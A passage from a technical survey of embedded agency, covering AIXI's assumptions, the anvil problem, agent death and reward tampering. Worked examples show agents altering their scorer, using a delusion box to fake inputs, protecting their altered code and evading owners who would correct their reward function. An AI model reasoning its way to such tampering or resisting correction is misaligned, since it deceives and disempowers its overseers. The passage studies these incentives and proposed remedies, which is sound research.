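Nash equilibrium cannot describe this cooperation, because it assumes that B's policy would stay the same if A chose differently. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define two alternatives. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent follows the policy that is best given its beliefs, including those about what its action reveals, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. An embedded equilibrium replaces the agents' private beliefs about untried actions with a shared account of how their policies are related.

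| Equilibrium | What A assumes about B when considering a different action | Can copies cooperate in a single round? |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | B's policy would stay the same | No |
| Subjective embedded | Whatever A's own beliefs imply | Yes |
| Embedded | Whatever the shared account implies | Yes, if it links their actions |

In repeated games with visible actions and known rewards, the agents provably approach a subjective embedded equilibrium if they have a grain of truth and give every possible action some positive probability. If they also all use the same ρ, their behaviour approaches an embedded equilibrium.

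The guarantee is much weaker when agents must also learn what the rewards are. Any set of deterministic policies is then a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. For instance, A may believe that any change in its behaviour would be disastrous, so it never changes and never discovers the mistake. Its policy can remain poor even if it perfectly predicts what actually happens.

Self-prediction is also not necessary for cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues show that a standard Bayesian agent cooperates above the same threshold if its list of hypotheses includes an environment that copies its action. This agent falsely believes that its cooperation causes B's, but nothing it observes contradicts the belief. The case for self-prediction is that it gives a better reason to take the hypothesis seriously.

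Meulemans and colleagues obtain the grain of truth for a list that includes every computable universe, building on AIXI, the theoretical agent described in the next section. They use an oracle, an imaginary device that solves problems no computer can solve in general. The oracle determines whether ρ gives a continuation more than a stated probability, and ρ itself covers programs that can use the same oracle.

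Random answers make such circular definitions possible. For example, a program could ask an oracle whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 than 0, then do the opposite of what the answer implies. A definite yes or no would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes or no at random with equal probability, the two outputs are equally likely, and neither answer contradicts the facts. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent oracle exists for their much larger problem, but all agents that use it must share one prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

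No real system can use this oracle. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that a neural network trained on data from interacting agents could play a similar role, because it predicts without simulating agents that simulate each other. Such a network may predict well, but the convergence theorems do not automatically apply to it.

The construction also relaxes the separate-agent assumption only partly. The agent can be uncertain about its own behaviour and learn about it from its actions, but the true universe still consists of a policy and an environment that exchange actions and observations. B can influence what A observes and therefore what A chooses, but it cannot damage or rewrite the calculation A uses to choose.

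### How long A's knowledge stays useful

Malenfant asks how long A's existing knowledge remains useful as B learns. Each time B updates, A faces a new MDP, so A has a continual learning problem even if it has stopped learning itself. B is part of A's environment throughout, so its learning does not literally move the agent-world boundary, though Malenfant describes it that way.

The analysis follows patterns that successful runs have in common, such as fetching a key before opening a door. Suppose each update changes B's action probabilities by at most d. The share of successful runs that contain a given pattern is then sure to stay above a chosen threshold for at least

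m p / (d (H − 1))

updates, rounded down. Here m is the initial margin above the threshold, p is the initial probability of success and H − 1 is the largest number of transitions in a run. If the pattern occurs in 95% of successes, the threshold is 80%, half of all runs succeed and a run has at most ten transitions, the pattern is safe for seven updates with d = 0.001. Updates a tenth as large make it safe for 75.

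The actual lifetime can be much longer, because many of B's updates may not affect the pattern. But Malenfant proves that if B's learning keeps working against the pattern, the pattern's lifetime is inversely proportional to B's learning rate. Exact calculations for a simulated two-player corridor matched this relationship almost perfectly.

Malenfant also tested whether the decline of a pattern gives early warning of failure. In Level-Based Foraging, a simulated task that requires agents to coordinate, the decline predicted failures with an old partner better than a falling reward did. Its average precision was 0.971, compared with 0.743 for the falling reward (the maximum is 1). But the result comes from only eight pairs of agents, and Malenfant chose the measure after the planned one had scored 0.526.

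Two larger studies, each with 64 runs and a fixed analysis plan, give firmer support for the warning signal. The signal scored 0.592 in a control task, where falling reward scored 0.355, and 0.384 in an image-recognition task, where a rival measure scored 0.345. Neither study used learned partners, so they are better evidence for the signal than for the account of how B's learning causes failure.

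The formula for A's MDP also requires B's policy to stay fixed during each episode and to depend only on the current state.

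## AIXI, a general learner placed outside its world

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a mathematical definition of an agent that can learn to act in any environment a computer program could produce. It does not need to be given a Markov state, and the environment's behaviour may change from one step to the next. AIXI still fully assumes that the agent is separate from its environment, so it shows the effects of that assumption without the other two. Meulemans and colleagues built their self-predicting agent on AIXI.

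### The formula

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives this rule for choosing the action at step k of a life that lasts m steps:

aₖ = arg max over aₖ of Σ(oₖrₖ) … max over aₘ of Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and returns observations o and rewards r, so it is a complete hypothesis about the environment. The last sum covers every program that would respond to the actions a₁ to aₘ with exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ, so it excludes programs that contradict what the agent has already observed. A program of ℓ(q) bits has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), which halves with each extra bit. The square bracket contains the total reward from now to the end. To its left, the formula alternates between averaging over what the environment might return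 and picking the best action in response, once for each remaining step.

Suppose an agent has two buttons and only two programs fit its experience after three steps. In the first program, which is 10 bits long, the left button always gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0. The second, which is 13 bits long, is the same except that the rewards swap at the fourth step. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the agent expects a reward of 0.89 from the left button at the fourth step and 0.11 from the right, and it presses left. If the reward is 0, the first program no longer fits, and the agent presses right from then on.

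In an MDP whose state leaves out the time, the swap would violate stationarity. For AIXI, it adds three bits to the program. AIXI does not need the Markov property either, since a program may use any part of the past. Although no history ever recurs, AIXI can still learn, because a short program that fits the past also makes predictions for histories that have never occurred. A preference for short programs thus replaces stationarity as the basis for predicting the future from the past. The program itself still never changes, even if the behaviour it produces does.

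No computer can evaluate the formula exactly. A program can produce successive guesses at the right action that eventually stop changing, but there is no general way to tell when they have stopped.

### What the formula takes for granted

The separate-agent assumption enters the formula in three places. One is every max after the first, which assumes that the same calculation will still be running, undamaged, when that step arrives. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) explains that AIXI can adapt its actions to what it observes, but nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. The paper compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who sees a screen and presses buttons but does not expect the game to reach into the room.

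The programs also receive the agent's actions as input and never produce them. The modelled world therefore does not include the calculation that picks an action, or the time, memory and heat that calculation would involve.

Finally, AIXI is more powerful than any environment it considers. It weighs every program at once, which no program can do, so none of those environments contains an exact copy of AIXI. A real machine has the opposite problem of being much smaller than its world.

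### An anvil above the hardware

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that AIXI, and a version of it with limited computing power, would eventually "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". *Anvil Problem* explains that AIXI's definition assumes it will keep choosing the best action even after an event that would predictably destroy or change the machine running it.

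Suppose that a robot controlled by AIXI will press a button ten times, choosing green or red each time. Green gives a reward of 1 and red gives nothing. Before it starts, the robot can collect a reward of 3 by reaching past a strong magnet, which would damage its processor and make it press buttons at random. Reaching for the reward is worth 3 + 5 = 8 on average, and leaving it alone is worth 10. If AIXI's programs describe the buttons correctly but don't include the damage to the robot's choices, the formula overestimates the value of reaching as 3 + 10 = 13, because that value is calculated as if the robot will still press green every time.

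Total destruction is a less clear case. AIXI can consider programs in which the sensors go blank after the anvil falls and the reward is 0 from then on. Suppose these have 90% of the weight, and programs in which the reward is 1 a step have the other 10%. With 100 steps left, dropping the anvil has an expected value of 10. An agent that expects 0.5 a step from carrying on will leave the anvil alone, but one that expects only 0.05 will drop it. Whether AIXI drops the anvil therefore depends on how it weighs programs that differ only about an event it has never experienced, whereas Yudkowsky's prediction suggests that the disaster is inevitable.

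In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) has an invented defender reply that AIXI could learn about such dangers safely. People could lower the reward as the robot lifts the anvil. They could also make small, reversible changes to its hardware, such as holding a magnet near a fuse to slow one arm. The defender argues that after eight harmful objects, an agent this good at finding patterns should recognise the ninth.

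Bensinger answers that the agent would learn what its supervisors punish, which may differ from what would destroy it. It would have no reason to avoid a hazard they had overlooked. It might notice that penalties come only when someone is near the button, and test the cliff edge once everyone has left. A small penalty for approaching a cliff may not outweigh the possibility of a large reward at the bottom.

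Some comments on Bensinger's post make a stronger case for learning. One reader imagines AIXI running on several machines in different places that share their data. When one machine is destroyed, AIXI loses the cameras and motors there and some of its reward. If this has happened nine times, a short program will probably predict the same losses for the tenth machine. No supervisor has to invent a penalty, because the losses are real. Another reader points out that small children also fail to grasp such dangers and survive because their parents watch them.

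Experience of this kind teaches AIXI to protect its sensors and motors, which its programs can describe as parts of the world, but it does not directly teach AIXI that damage can change its choices. *Anvil Problem* mentions an argument that carefully redefining how AIXI behaves after actions it would not have chosen may solve the problem in practice. Suppose that engineers briefly hold a weak magnet to the robot's processor and the robot presses red. In the usual version, AIXI treats red as its own choice and learns only that red brought no reward. A redefined AIXI recalculates which button it should have pressed, gets green, and sees that the world responded as if it had pressed red. It then gives more weight to programs in which magnets scramble button presses, and the predicted value of reaching past the strong magnet can fall from 13 to the correct 8.

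The redefined agent still places the fault between its decision and the button, not in the decision itself. This makes no difference to the choice about the magnet. But the method requires engineers to first arrange harmless accidents that resemble the dangerous ones closely enough for AIXI to generalise.

### Death as missing probability

AIXI does have one way to represent its own end. Some programs stop producing output after a while, and no general method can identify them all in advance. The probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next percepts, each an observation with its reward, can therefore add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying:

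L(h, a) = 1 − Σₑ ν(e | h, a)

Here ν(e | h, a) is the probability of percept e after history h and action a. If the probabilities of all possible percepts sum to 0.9, the missing 0.1 adds nothing to the expected reward. Martin and colleagues prove that the agent acts exactly as if it had a 10% chance of entering a state where the reward is always 0.

An agent's attitude to death then depends on where the designer puts zero on the reward scale. Suppose that carrying on for ten steps would bring 0.6 a step. Subtracting 1 from every reward would not change the best policy in an ordinary MDP without a last step, but here it reverses the choice:

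| Outcome over ten steps | Original rewards | Every reward lowered by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 6 | −4 |
| Percepts stop | 0 | 0 |
| Enter an ordinary state with reward 0 | 0 | −10 |

Martin and colleagues treat an agent's death as the end of its percepts, after which it receives no reward. They prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards cannot be negative and seeks it if they are all negative, because receiving no reward is then the best outcome. They tentatively suggest negative rewards as a safety measure, since such an agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, but they add that an agent trying to destroy itself would be dangerous too.

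Survival also makes AIXI more confident that it is safe. Suppose it initially gives equal weight to a risky environment, with a 10% chance of death at every step, and a safe one that is otherwise identical. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the risky environment by 0.9. After 20 steps, AIXI gives the risky environment a probability of about 11% and puts the chance of dying at the next step at 1.1%, even if the environment is risky and the true chance is still 10%.

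This is correct Bayesian reasoning, and an outside observer of the same robot would draw the same conclusion. But the observer can also watch other robots die, while AIXI can never observe its own death, the one event that would be evidence against its safety. In the risky environment only 12% of agents survive for 20 steps, so most die before they become this overconfident.

The effect is limited to risks that the agent takes. If jumping off a cliff would kill it and it never jumps, its survival is no evidence that jumping is safe. AIXI can therefore keep treating an anvil it has never dropped as dangerous, if it gave that danger enough weight from the start. Bensinger objects in the comments that a program that stops is closer to predicting that everything ends than to predicting a world without AIXI. The difference matters for an agent whose goals concern what happens after its death.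 AIXI's goal is the reward it receives, so the two predictions are equally bad for it.

### Four problems for an agent inside its world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts a man playing a video game with a woman who is part of the world she is trying to change. AIXI is a good theory of the player, but the paper argues that no comparable theory exists for an embedded agent, which is smaller than its environment, is made of the same material and can be changed by it. The paper divides the difficulty into four overlapping problems.

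The first is decision theory. AIXI compares actions by feeding each one into its programs, but an embedded agent's choice is a fact about the world. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent that can take $5 or $10 knows its own source code. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "taking the $5 gives x, and taking the $10 gives y". If it finds one where x is larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time to search, it always takes the $5.

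The problem comes from the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If the statement had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5. Both halves of the statement would then be true, the second because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of the statement would make it true, and the agent can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, it follows that the statement does have a proof. Using probabilities instead does not help an agent that is certain to take the $5, because calculating the expected value of taking the $10 requires dividing by the probability of taking it, which is zero.

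The second problem is that a small agent inside a large world may have no correct model of that world among its hypotheses, whereas AIXI's list includes every computable environment. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40%, and starts with even odds between them. Each head multiplies the odds of the first by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. With ten more heads than tails, the agent is 98% sure of the first hypothesis. If the tosses continue, tails will at some point be ten ahead, and the agent will be just as sure of the second. It never settles on one hypothesis, however much data it gets, though it would if 50% were on its list.

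An embedded agent can also build its own replacement, which leads to the problem of delegation. Suppose a program that schedules trains writes a better scheduler to take over. The old scheduler can test the new one on past timetables but cannot predict all of its decisions, because if it could, it would not need a replacement. It must base its trust on general reasoning about the new scheduler, which in turn must work out its less capable author's goal.

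The last problem is that an agent's subsystems may have goals that conflict with its own. An agent that wants to save the world may create a part of itself that is only trying to make money. That part could propose plans that look like ordinary business but would destroy the world for profit. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a sufficiently broad search for good solutions might produce such a part by accident. AIXI may have this problem too, because some of the programs it weighs simulate agents with their own goals, and those agents might try to influence its predictions.

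### Moving the agent's actions into the model

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) went furthest in removing the separation between agent and environment. In its most extreme model, as Wyeth and Hutter describe it, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe, and the universe can rewrite those bits like any others. The agent has no separate interface for receiving percepts and returning actions, so a designer can only ask which initial bits would lead to the best future. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

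Another approach keeps actions and percepts but lets the agent treat its own actions as evidence. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), Everitt, Leike and Hutter extended causal and evidential decision theory from single choices to sequences of actions and observations. Suppose that half of all robots have a hidden fault that will reduce their reward by 10 later. Faulty robots press a red button 90% of the time and fault-free ones 10% of the time, and pressing it adds 1 to the reward. A causal reasoner keeps the probability of a fault at 50% whether or not it presses, so it expects −4 from pressing and −5 from not pressing, and it presses. An evidential reasoner calculates that a robot has a 90% chance of being faulty if it presses and a 10% chance if it doesn't. It therefore expects −8 from pressing and −1 from not pressing, and it doesn't press.

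An evidential reasoner facing a sequence of decisions can condition on its next action alone or on its whole plan. The joint AIXI that Wyeth and Hutter study conditions on the next action alone. Its programs produce the whole history, actions as well as percepts, and the agent estimates which percept is likely to follow each possible next action. Programs that predicted the agent's latest action gain weight, as in Meulemans and colleagues' agent.

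Many researchers had assumed without proof that joint AIXI would fail. Wyeth and Hutter tested this in about the simplest environment possible, which returns each action as the next percept, so an agent that chooses 1 sees 1. They proved that for some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI's model never becomes reliably certain of this rule. The programs in the model have to predict actions as well as percepts, so a program that predicts the actions well can gain weight even if it is wrong about the percepts.

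The theorem concerns the probability the model gives to the whole sequence of correct percepts. If the copying rule takes 10 bits, this probability always stays above roughly 1/1,024 in ordinary AIXI's model, but it can fall to zero in joint AIXI's. For instance, if the model gives the correct percept a probability of 0.9 at every hundredth step and 1 at all the others, the probability of the whole sequence is about 0.00003 after 10,000 steps.

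Such failures require an adversary to choose the actions, in a sequence that no computer program could generate. Joint AIXI picks its own actions and may never produce such a sequence, so whether it would behave well in practice remains an open question.

If the probabilities are rescaled at every step so that they add up to 1, the model provably learns to predict any deterministic environment whose percepts never stop, whatever actions the agent takes. Wyeth and Hutter think this is unlikely to extend to environments with randomness, but the question is open. Rescaling also removes the missing probability, so under Martin and colleagues' interpretation the agent can no longer represent death as an end to its percepts. It could still predict an endless series of blank percepts with no reward.

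Joint AIXI models the agent's actions but not the calculation that chooses them. None of the programs on the agent's list can perform that calculation, so the list does not include the process that produces the agent's history. Wyeth and Hutter regard AIXI with a reflective oracle, the device that lets agents reason consistently about one another, as an excellent answer to this mismatch. They say its main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power.

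### An agent built out of its world

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) starts with the world and builds a limited agent inside it. The world must be able to run any algorithm, and every small part of it must follow the same local rule. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The present grid determines the next one by a rule that never changes, so the world as a whole is Markov and stationary.

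In Conway's Game of Life, the present condition of a single cell is not a Markov state. Suppose an observer sees only one cell, which is alive. If it belongs to an isolated square of four live cells, it will stay alive. If it is at the end of an isolated row of three, it will die at the next step and return at the one after. The observer can tell these two cases apart by remembering whether the cell was alive one step ago, so the cell's past helps predict its future even when its present condition is known.

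Stationarity can seem to fail as well. A glider, a small pattern that moves one cell diagonally every four steps, might start 250 cells away from the square and destroy it after about 1,000 steps. The observer would see a cell that had always stayed alive suddenly behave differently, though the rule of the world had not changed.

Lewandowski and colleagues represent the agent as an automaton, a region of the world with input cells, output cells and an internal state. They prove that if outside influences reach the internal state only through the inputs, the agent faces a POMDP with infinitely many hidden states. The operator in the machine example could restore the Markov property by calculating a belief state. Here the agent would have to store its beliefs in its own cells, and n cells that are each alive or dead have only 2ⁿ possible arrangements. A larger agent would have the same problem,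 because the world that contains it is always larger. The result therefore supports the big world hypothesis without an artificial limit on the agent's memory.

It also shows how separate an agent and its environment can remain when both are part of one world. If the inputs include every cell bordering the agent, a glider that wrecks the agent counts as an input, and the wreckage still follows the local rule. The region can still be described as a fixed policy in a POMDP, even though it may no longer contain anything that pursues a goal. If the inputs are only a few sensor cells, a collision elsewhere violates the theorem's condition.

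An agent too small for its world may need to keep learning, and Lewandowski and colleagues propose interactivity as a measure of its ability to do so. Interactivity is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but its past makes that behaviour much easier to predict. In practice, they subtract the total squared prediction error of a model that keeps learning from that of a frozen copy. If the frozen copy's error is 10 and the learning model's is 4, interactivity is 6. If learning stops, the two errors are equal and interactivity is 0.

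An agent that maximises this measure therefore does worse if it stops learning, but that follows largely from the measure's definition. It does not show that an embedded agent with an ordinary reward must keep learning forever. In the experiment, agents observed only their own actions. Deep networks with a common nonlinear component failed to sustain interactivity, while purely linear ones sustained it, and larger linear networks did better. The experiment shows how well different networks keep adapting, but not how they would cope with an outside world, because it didn't include one.

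### Where separation is accurate enough

For many tasks, none of this matters much. Hutter describes an approximation of AIXI that learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. It combined a prediction method from data compression with a search method that had succeeded in computer Go. No move in Pac-Man can damage the program that is playing, and the game can pause while the program calculates. Hutter is more cautious about robots, and suggests making part of a robot's reward depend on its battery and the condition of its body. He expects that without a teacher, the robot would at first run out of power.

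Suppose that the total reward from a task lies between 0 and R, and that the chance of the world altering the agent during the task is at most δ, whatever policy the agent follows. Ignoring that possibility changes the estimated value of each policy by at most δR, so the policy that looks best is worth at most 2δR less than the one that is best. For a chess program with a reward of 1 for winning and a one-in-a-million chance of a hardware fault, the shortfall is at most 0.000002.

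The bound requires the chance of damage to be at most δ whatever policy the agent follows. A robot may almost never have an accident in ordinary use, but if it can drop an anvil on its own processor, at least one policy makes damage nearly certain. In that case δ is close to 1, and the bound guarantees nothing.

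## An agent that can reach the source of its reward

A robot that can drop an anvil on its own processor can probably also reach whatever computes its reward. An MDP treats the reward function as given, but in a real system the reward comes from a program, a sensor or a person in the world the agent acts on. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) therefore distinguishes the intended reward, which encourages the task the designers have in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. A standard reinforcement learner maximises the observed reward.

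Take an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 that earns 1 a step for honest work. Working for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The agent could instead spend three steps, with a reward of 0, altering its scorer, the program that computes the reward. The altered scorer pays 10 a step whatever the agent does, so this plan is worth

0.9³ × 10/(1 − 0.9) = 72.9

Altering the scorer remains the better plan even if it takes 21 steps. Guarding the scorer helps only if the protection is reliable. Even if a failed attempt meant a reward of 0 forever, the agent would do better by trying whenever its chance of success was above 14%. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defences. If the scorer is a person, the agent may be able to change that person's judgement instead, as the recommender did with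 its users.

### Putting the scorer in the state

If the state describes only the work, stationarity fails in this example, because the same work earns a reward of 1 before the alteration and 10 after it. The usual fix is to add the scorer's condition to the state. After the agent alters the scorer, the value A satisfies A = 10 + 0.9A, so A = 100. While the scorer is intact, the agent can choose between honest work, with a value of 10, and altering the scorer, with a value of 0.9³ × 100 = 72.9.

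The enlarged model is Markov and stationary. It also keeps the agent separate from its environment, since the textbook convention already places the computation of reward outside the agent. The model correctly describes how the agent can alter the source of its reward, and the optimal policy in the model is to do so.

The enlarged model also doesn't show that anything is wrong. Suppose a workshop spends three steps installing a machine that then makes ten items a step instead of one. A model of the workshop would have exactly the same states, transition probabilities and rewards as the agent's, but installing the machine is a sensible investment. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a standard MDP cannot determine whether an agent is tampering with its reward function. The designers must also specify which part of the world is the reward function and under what conditions they expect it to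 match the intended one, for example that the agent does not rewrite the function's code or avoid corrections.

Jiang gives an example in which redrawing the agent-environment boundary changes what a standard theorem guarantees but not how the learner behaves or how much reward it receives. Two situations are equally common, and the only available action gives a reward of 1 in the first and 0 in the second, so the learner receives 0.5 on average. It cannot tell the situations apart and predicts 0.5 for both. If the step that merges them is treated as part of the environment, there is only one state, the prediction is correct, and the theorem guarantees an average reward of 0.5. If that step is treated as part of the agent, there are two states, the prediction is wrong in both, and the theorem guarantees only −0.5.

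Moving the boundary can also change the optimal policy. If the state includes a simulator's random-number generator, a policy can anticipate events that seem random to an agent that sees only the screen. But the expected return of a fixed policy from a given start does not depend on the boundary. Jiang's boundaries divide up the processing of observations and do not move the source of the reward, but the same reasoning applies to the scorer. As long as the agent maximises the number that the scorer sends, altering the scorer is worth 72.9 wherever the modeller draws the boundary. To change that value, the designers have to change what the agent maximises.

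### Judging the future by the present function

Everitt and colleagues credit one such change to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. At step k, the agent predicts the states each plan would lead to and scores them all with the reward function in force at step k. If Θₜ describes the reward function at step t, the agent replaces the first of these sums with the second:

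Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

This is current-reward-function optimisation. In the example, the original function gives at most 1 per step after the alteration, so the plan is worth at most 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. Honest work is worth 10, so the agent keeps working. The agent can still predict that the altered scorer would send it a 10 at every step, but it does not use those numbers to value the plan. The method requires a function that the agent can apply to predicted states, so receiving a number after each action is not enough.

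An agent that judges its future by its present reward function may resist attempts to correct that function. Suppose the function mistakenly gives a reward of 1 for each step spent collecting rocks and nothing for collecting diamonds, which the owners want. The owners will correct it after the next step unless the agent spends that step evading them. If the agent evades them, it gets 0 for that step but can collect rocks from then on, which is worth 9 under the present function. If it accepts correction, it gets 1 for collecting a rock now but will collect diamonds afterwards, which is worth 0 under the present function. Accepting correction is therefore worth only 1, so the agent evades its owners.

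A second version of the agent plans as if it would keep collecting rocks even if its reward function were corrected, so it values accepting correction at 10 and evading it at 9. It accepts, and the corrected function then leads it to collect diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call the first version "TI-considering" and the second "TI-ignoring", where TI stands for time inconsistency, a change in what the agent pursues from one step to the next. The TI-considering agent protects its reward function from accidents, but also from its owners. The TI-ignoring agent lets its owners correct the function but has no reason to protect it from accidents.

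Everitt and colleagues analyse these incentives with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something as a means to reward only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to a reward it is maximising. For an ordinary learner, such a path runs from an action through the later reward function to the later reward. Using the present reward function instead removes this path. In the TI-considering version, a longer path remains, from the action to the later reward function, then to the agent's later action and the resulting state. The TI-ignoring version removes that path too. The diagrams can prove that an incentive is absent, but not that one exists.

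### Learning what the designers intended

Two other remedies let an agent plan for corrections without resisting them. In direct learning, the agent treats the user's feedback as evidence about a hidden intended reward function, much as the machine's operator treated defective items as evidence of wear. Falsifying the feedback would not change the hidden function, so the agent gains nothing by doing so. A counterfactual agent predicts which reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy, and maximises that function.

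Everitt and colleagues compare the remedies in a small grid where the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The scorer initially rewards rocks, though the user wants diamonds. Visiting the user corrects the scorer, while stepping on certain squares changes the reward it gives for rocks or diamonds.

| What the agent maximises | What it does in the grid | What the remedy relies on |
|---|---|---|
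| Observed reward | Makes the scorer pay for both, then collects both | – |
| Present function, TI-considering | Avoids the user and collects rocks | The function affects the world only through the agent's actions, scores only the state of the world and gives no clues about what will happen there |
| Present function, TI-ignoring | Accepts correction and collects diamonds | The function affects the world only through the agent's actions and scores only the state of the world |
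| Intended reward, learned directly | Visits the user, then collects diamonds | A correct model of how feedback relates to the user's wishes |
| Function the user would have chosen | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds | Accurate predictions of what the user would have done under the harmless policy |

These conditions can fail in practice. If other agents can read the reward function, it affects the world directly, and an agent may want to change it to persuade them that it will cooperate. Direct learning is especially sensitive to its assumptions because the agent never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn from experience how feedback relates to that reward. The designers must specify the relationship, and if they get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. A counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction because the user would not have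 made it under the harmless policy. Both kinds of agent also have a reason to seek more information about what the user wants, which is usually welcome but could lead them to interrogate the user forcefully.

### False inputs to an intact scorer

An agent can also feed its reward function false information without changing the function itself. Everitt and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its satellite receiver. The bug makes the car appear to have arrived, so it stops driving.

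Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study this possibility with a delusion box, an imaginary device between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step, the agent acts on the world and gives the box a program, which turns the world's output into what the agent observes. They consider four agents modelled on AIXI that differ in what they maximise.

The reward-seeking agent uses the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum. Let P be its probability that the box exists and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth more than P a step. Not using it is worth less than P r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn the maximum in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

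P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If honest behaviour earns 0.5 on average, this happens by the time the agent is two-thirds sure that the box exists. If it earns 0.9, this happens by the time the agent is 91% sure.

An agent that seeks a particular goal uses the box to produce the observations that count as success, if that is quicker than achieving the goal. An agent that seeks correct predictions uses the box to make its input constant. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids using the box all the time, because the box's output can teach it nothing about the world outside. Such an agent is of little help to a designer who needs a job done, since it is interested in the job only as something to learn from.

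Ring and Orseau then let the world read and rewrite the agent's code. In a simple case, where the only alternative to the original program is one that always receives 0, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. The box already gives it the maximum reward, so it can only try to avoid losing that reward. In the earlier example, suppose that after each step there is a 1% chance that someone permanently stops the altered scorer and the reward falls to 0. The value of the altered scorer is then 10/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99) = 91.7 instead of 100. Removing that 1% chance is worth 8.3 to the agent, nearly as much as the total value of always working honestly.

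Using the present reward function doesn't solve this problem, because that function also gives the maximum reward when its inputs are false. Ring and Orseau note that Schmidhuber's self-rewriting agent would still use the box. Everitt and colleagues describe two remedies for false inputs. The first bases the reward on the whole history of actions and observations. If some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, a function that gives reward only while the agent follows that policy cannot reward false inputs. But designers who know such a policy could usually program it directly.

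The second remedy, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, bases the reward on the agent's belief about the world. Suppose an agent sticks pictures of diamonds on its camera lens. It now sees diamonds everywhere, but it knows it put the pictures there, so its belief about the number of real diamonds doesn't change and neither does its reward.

The scorer must then interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. One predictive model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while a retrained model represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour in the second. The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal whether the task is complete, or its beliefs will contain nothing useful to reward. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts that the approach needs an accurate model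 of the world, but argues that an agent without one would fail in much simpler ways, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

Everitt and colleagues show that remedies for tampering with the reward function can work together with remedies for tampering with its inputs. Their analysis covers agents that learn while in use and pursue a fixed task. It does not provide a good reward function, and an agent with no reason to tamper will still maximise a badly chosen one.

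### What a reward tells the agent

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent that learns its goal from rewards can't tell whether the goal is the reward itself or the outcome it is meant to report. Suppose that people send a robot a reward of 1 whenever it cleans the floor. The goal could be a clean floor, or it could be the sending of the 1. In ordinary work the two always occur together, so the robot gets no evidence favoring either explanation. If the robot makes the people send a 1 while the floor is dirty, it still receives a 1, which gives it no reason to doubt that the 1 was the goal.

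A small doubt about whether the work is what counts can be enough to make tampering attractive. The earlier agent, which can alter its scorer in three steps, could resume honest work afterwards. This plan is worth 7.29 if the work is what counts and 72.9 if the score is what counts, while never altering the scorer is worth 10 in either case. The agent therefore does better by altering the scorer once it thinks the probability that the score is what counts is above about 4%.

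Cohen and colleagues' conclusion applies to an idealised agent and depends on a few assumptions. In an article for The Decoder, a technology news site, they go further and claim that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. They also discuss several proposed remedies and their concerns about them. One such remedy is myopia, as in a recommender that maximises only today's reward. In the three-step example, an agent with a discount factor below 0.46 prefers honest work, but it also would not spend three steps installing the workshop's new machine. If altering the scorer took only one step, the discount factor would have to be below 0.1 for the agent to prefer honest work.

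### Whether training produces an agent that seeks reward

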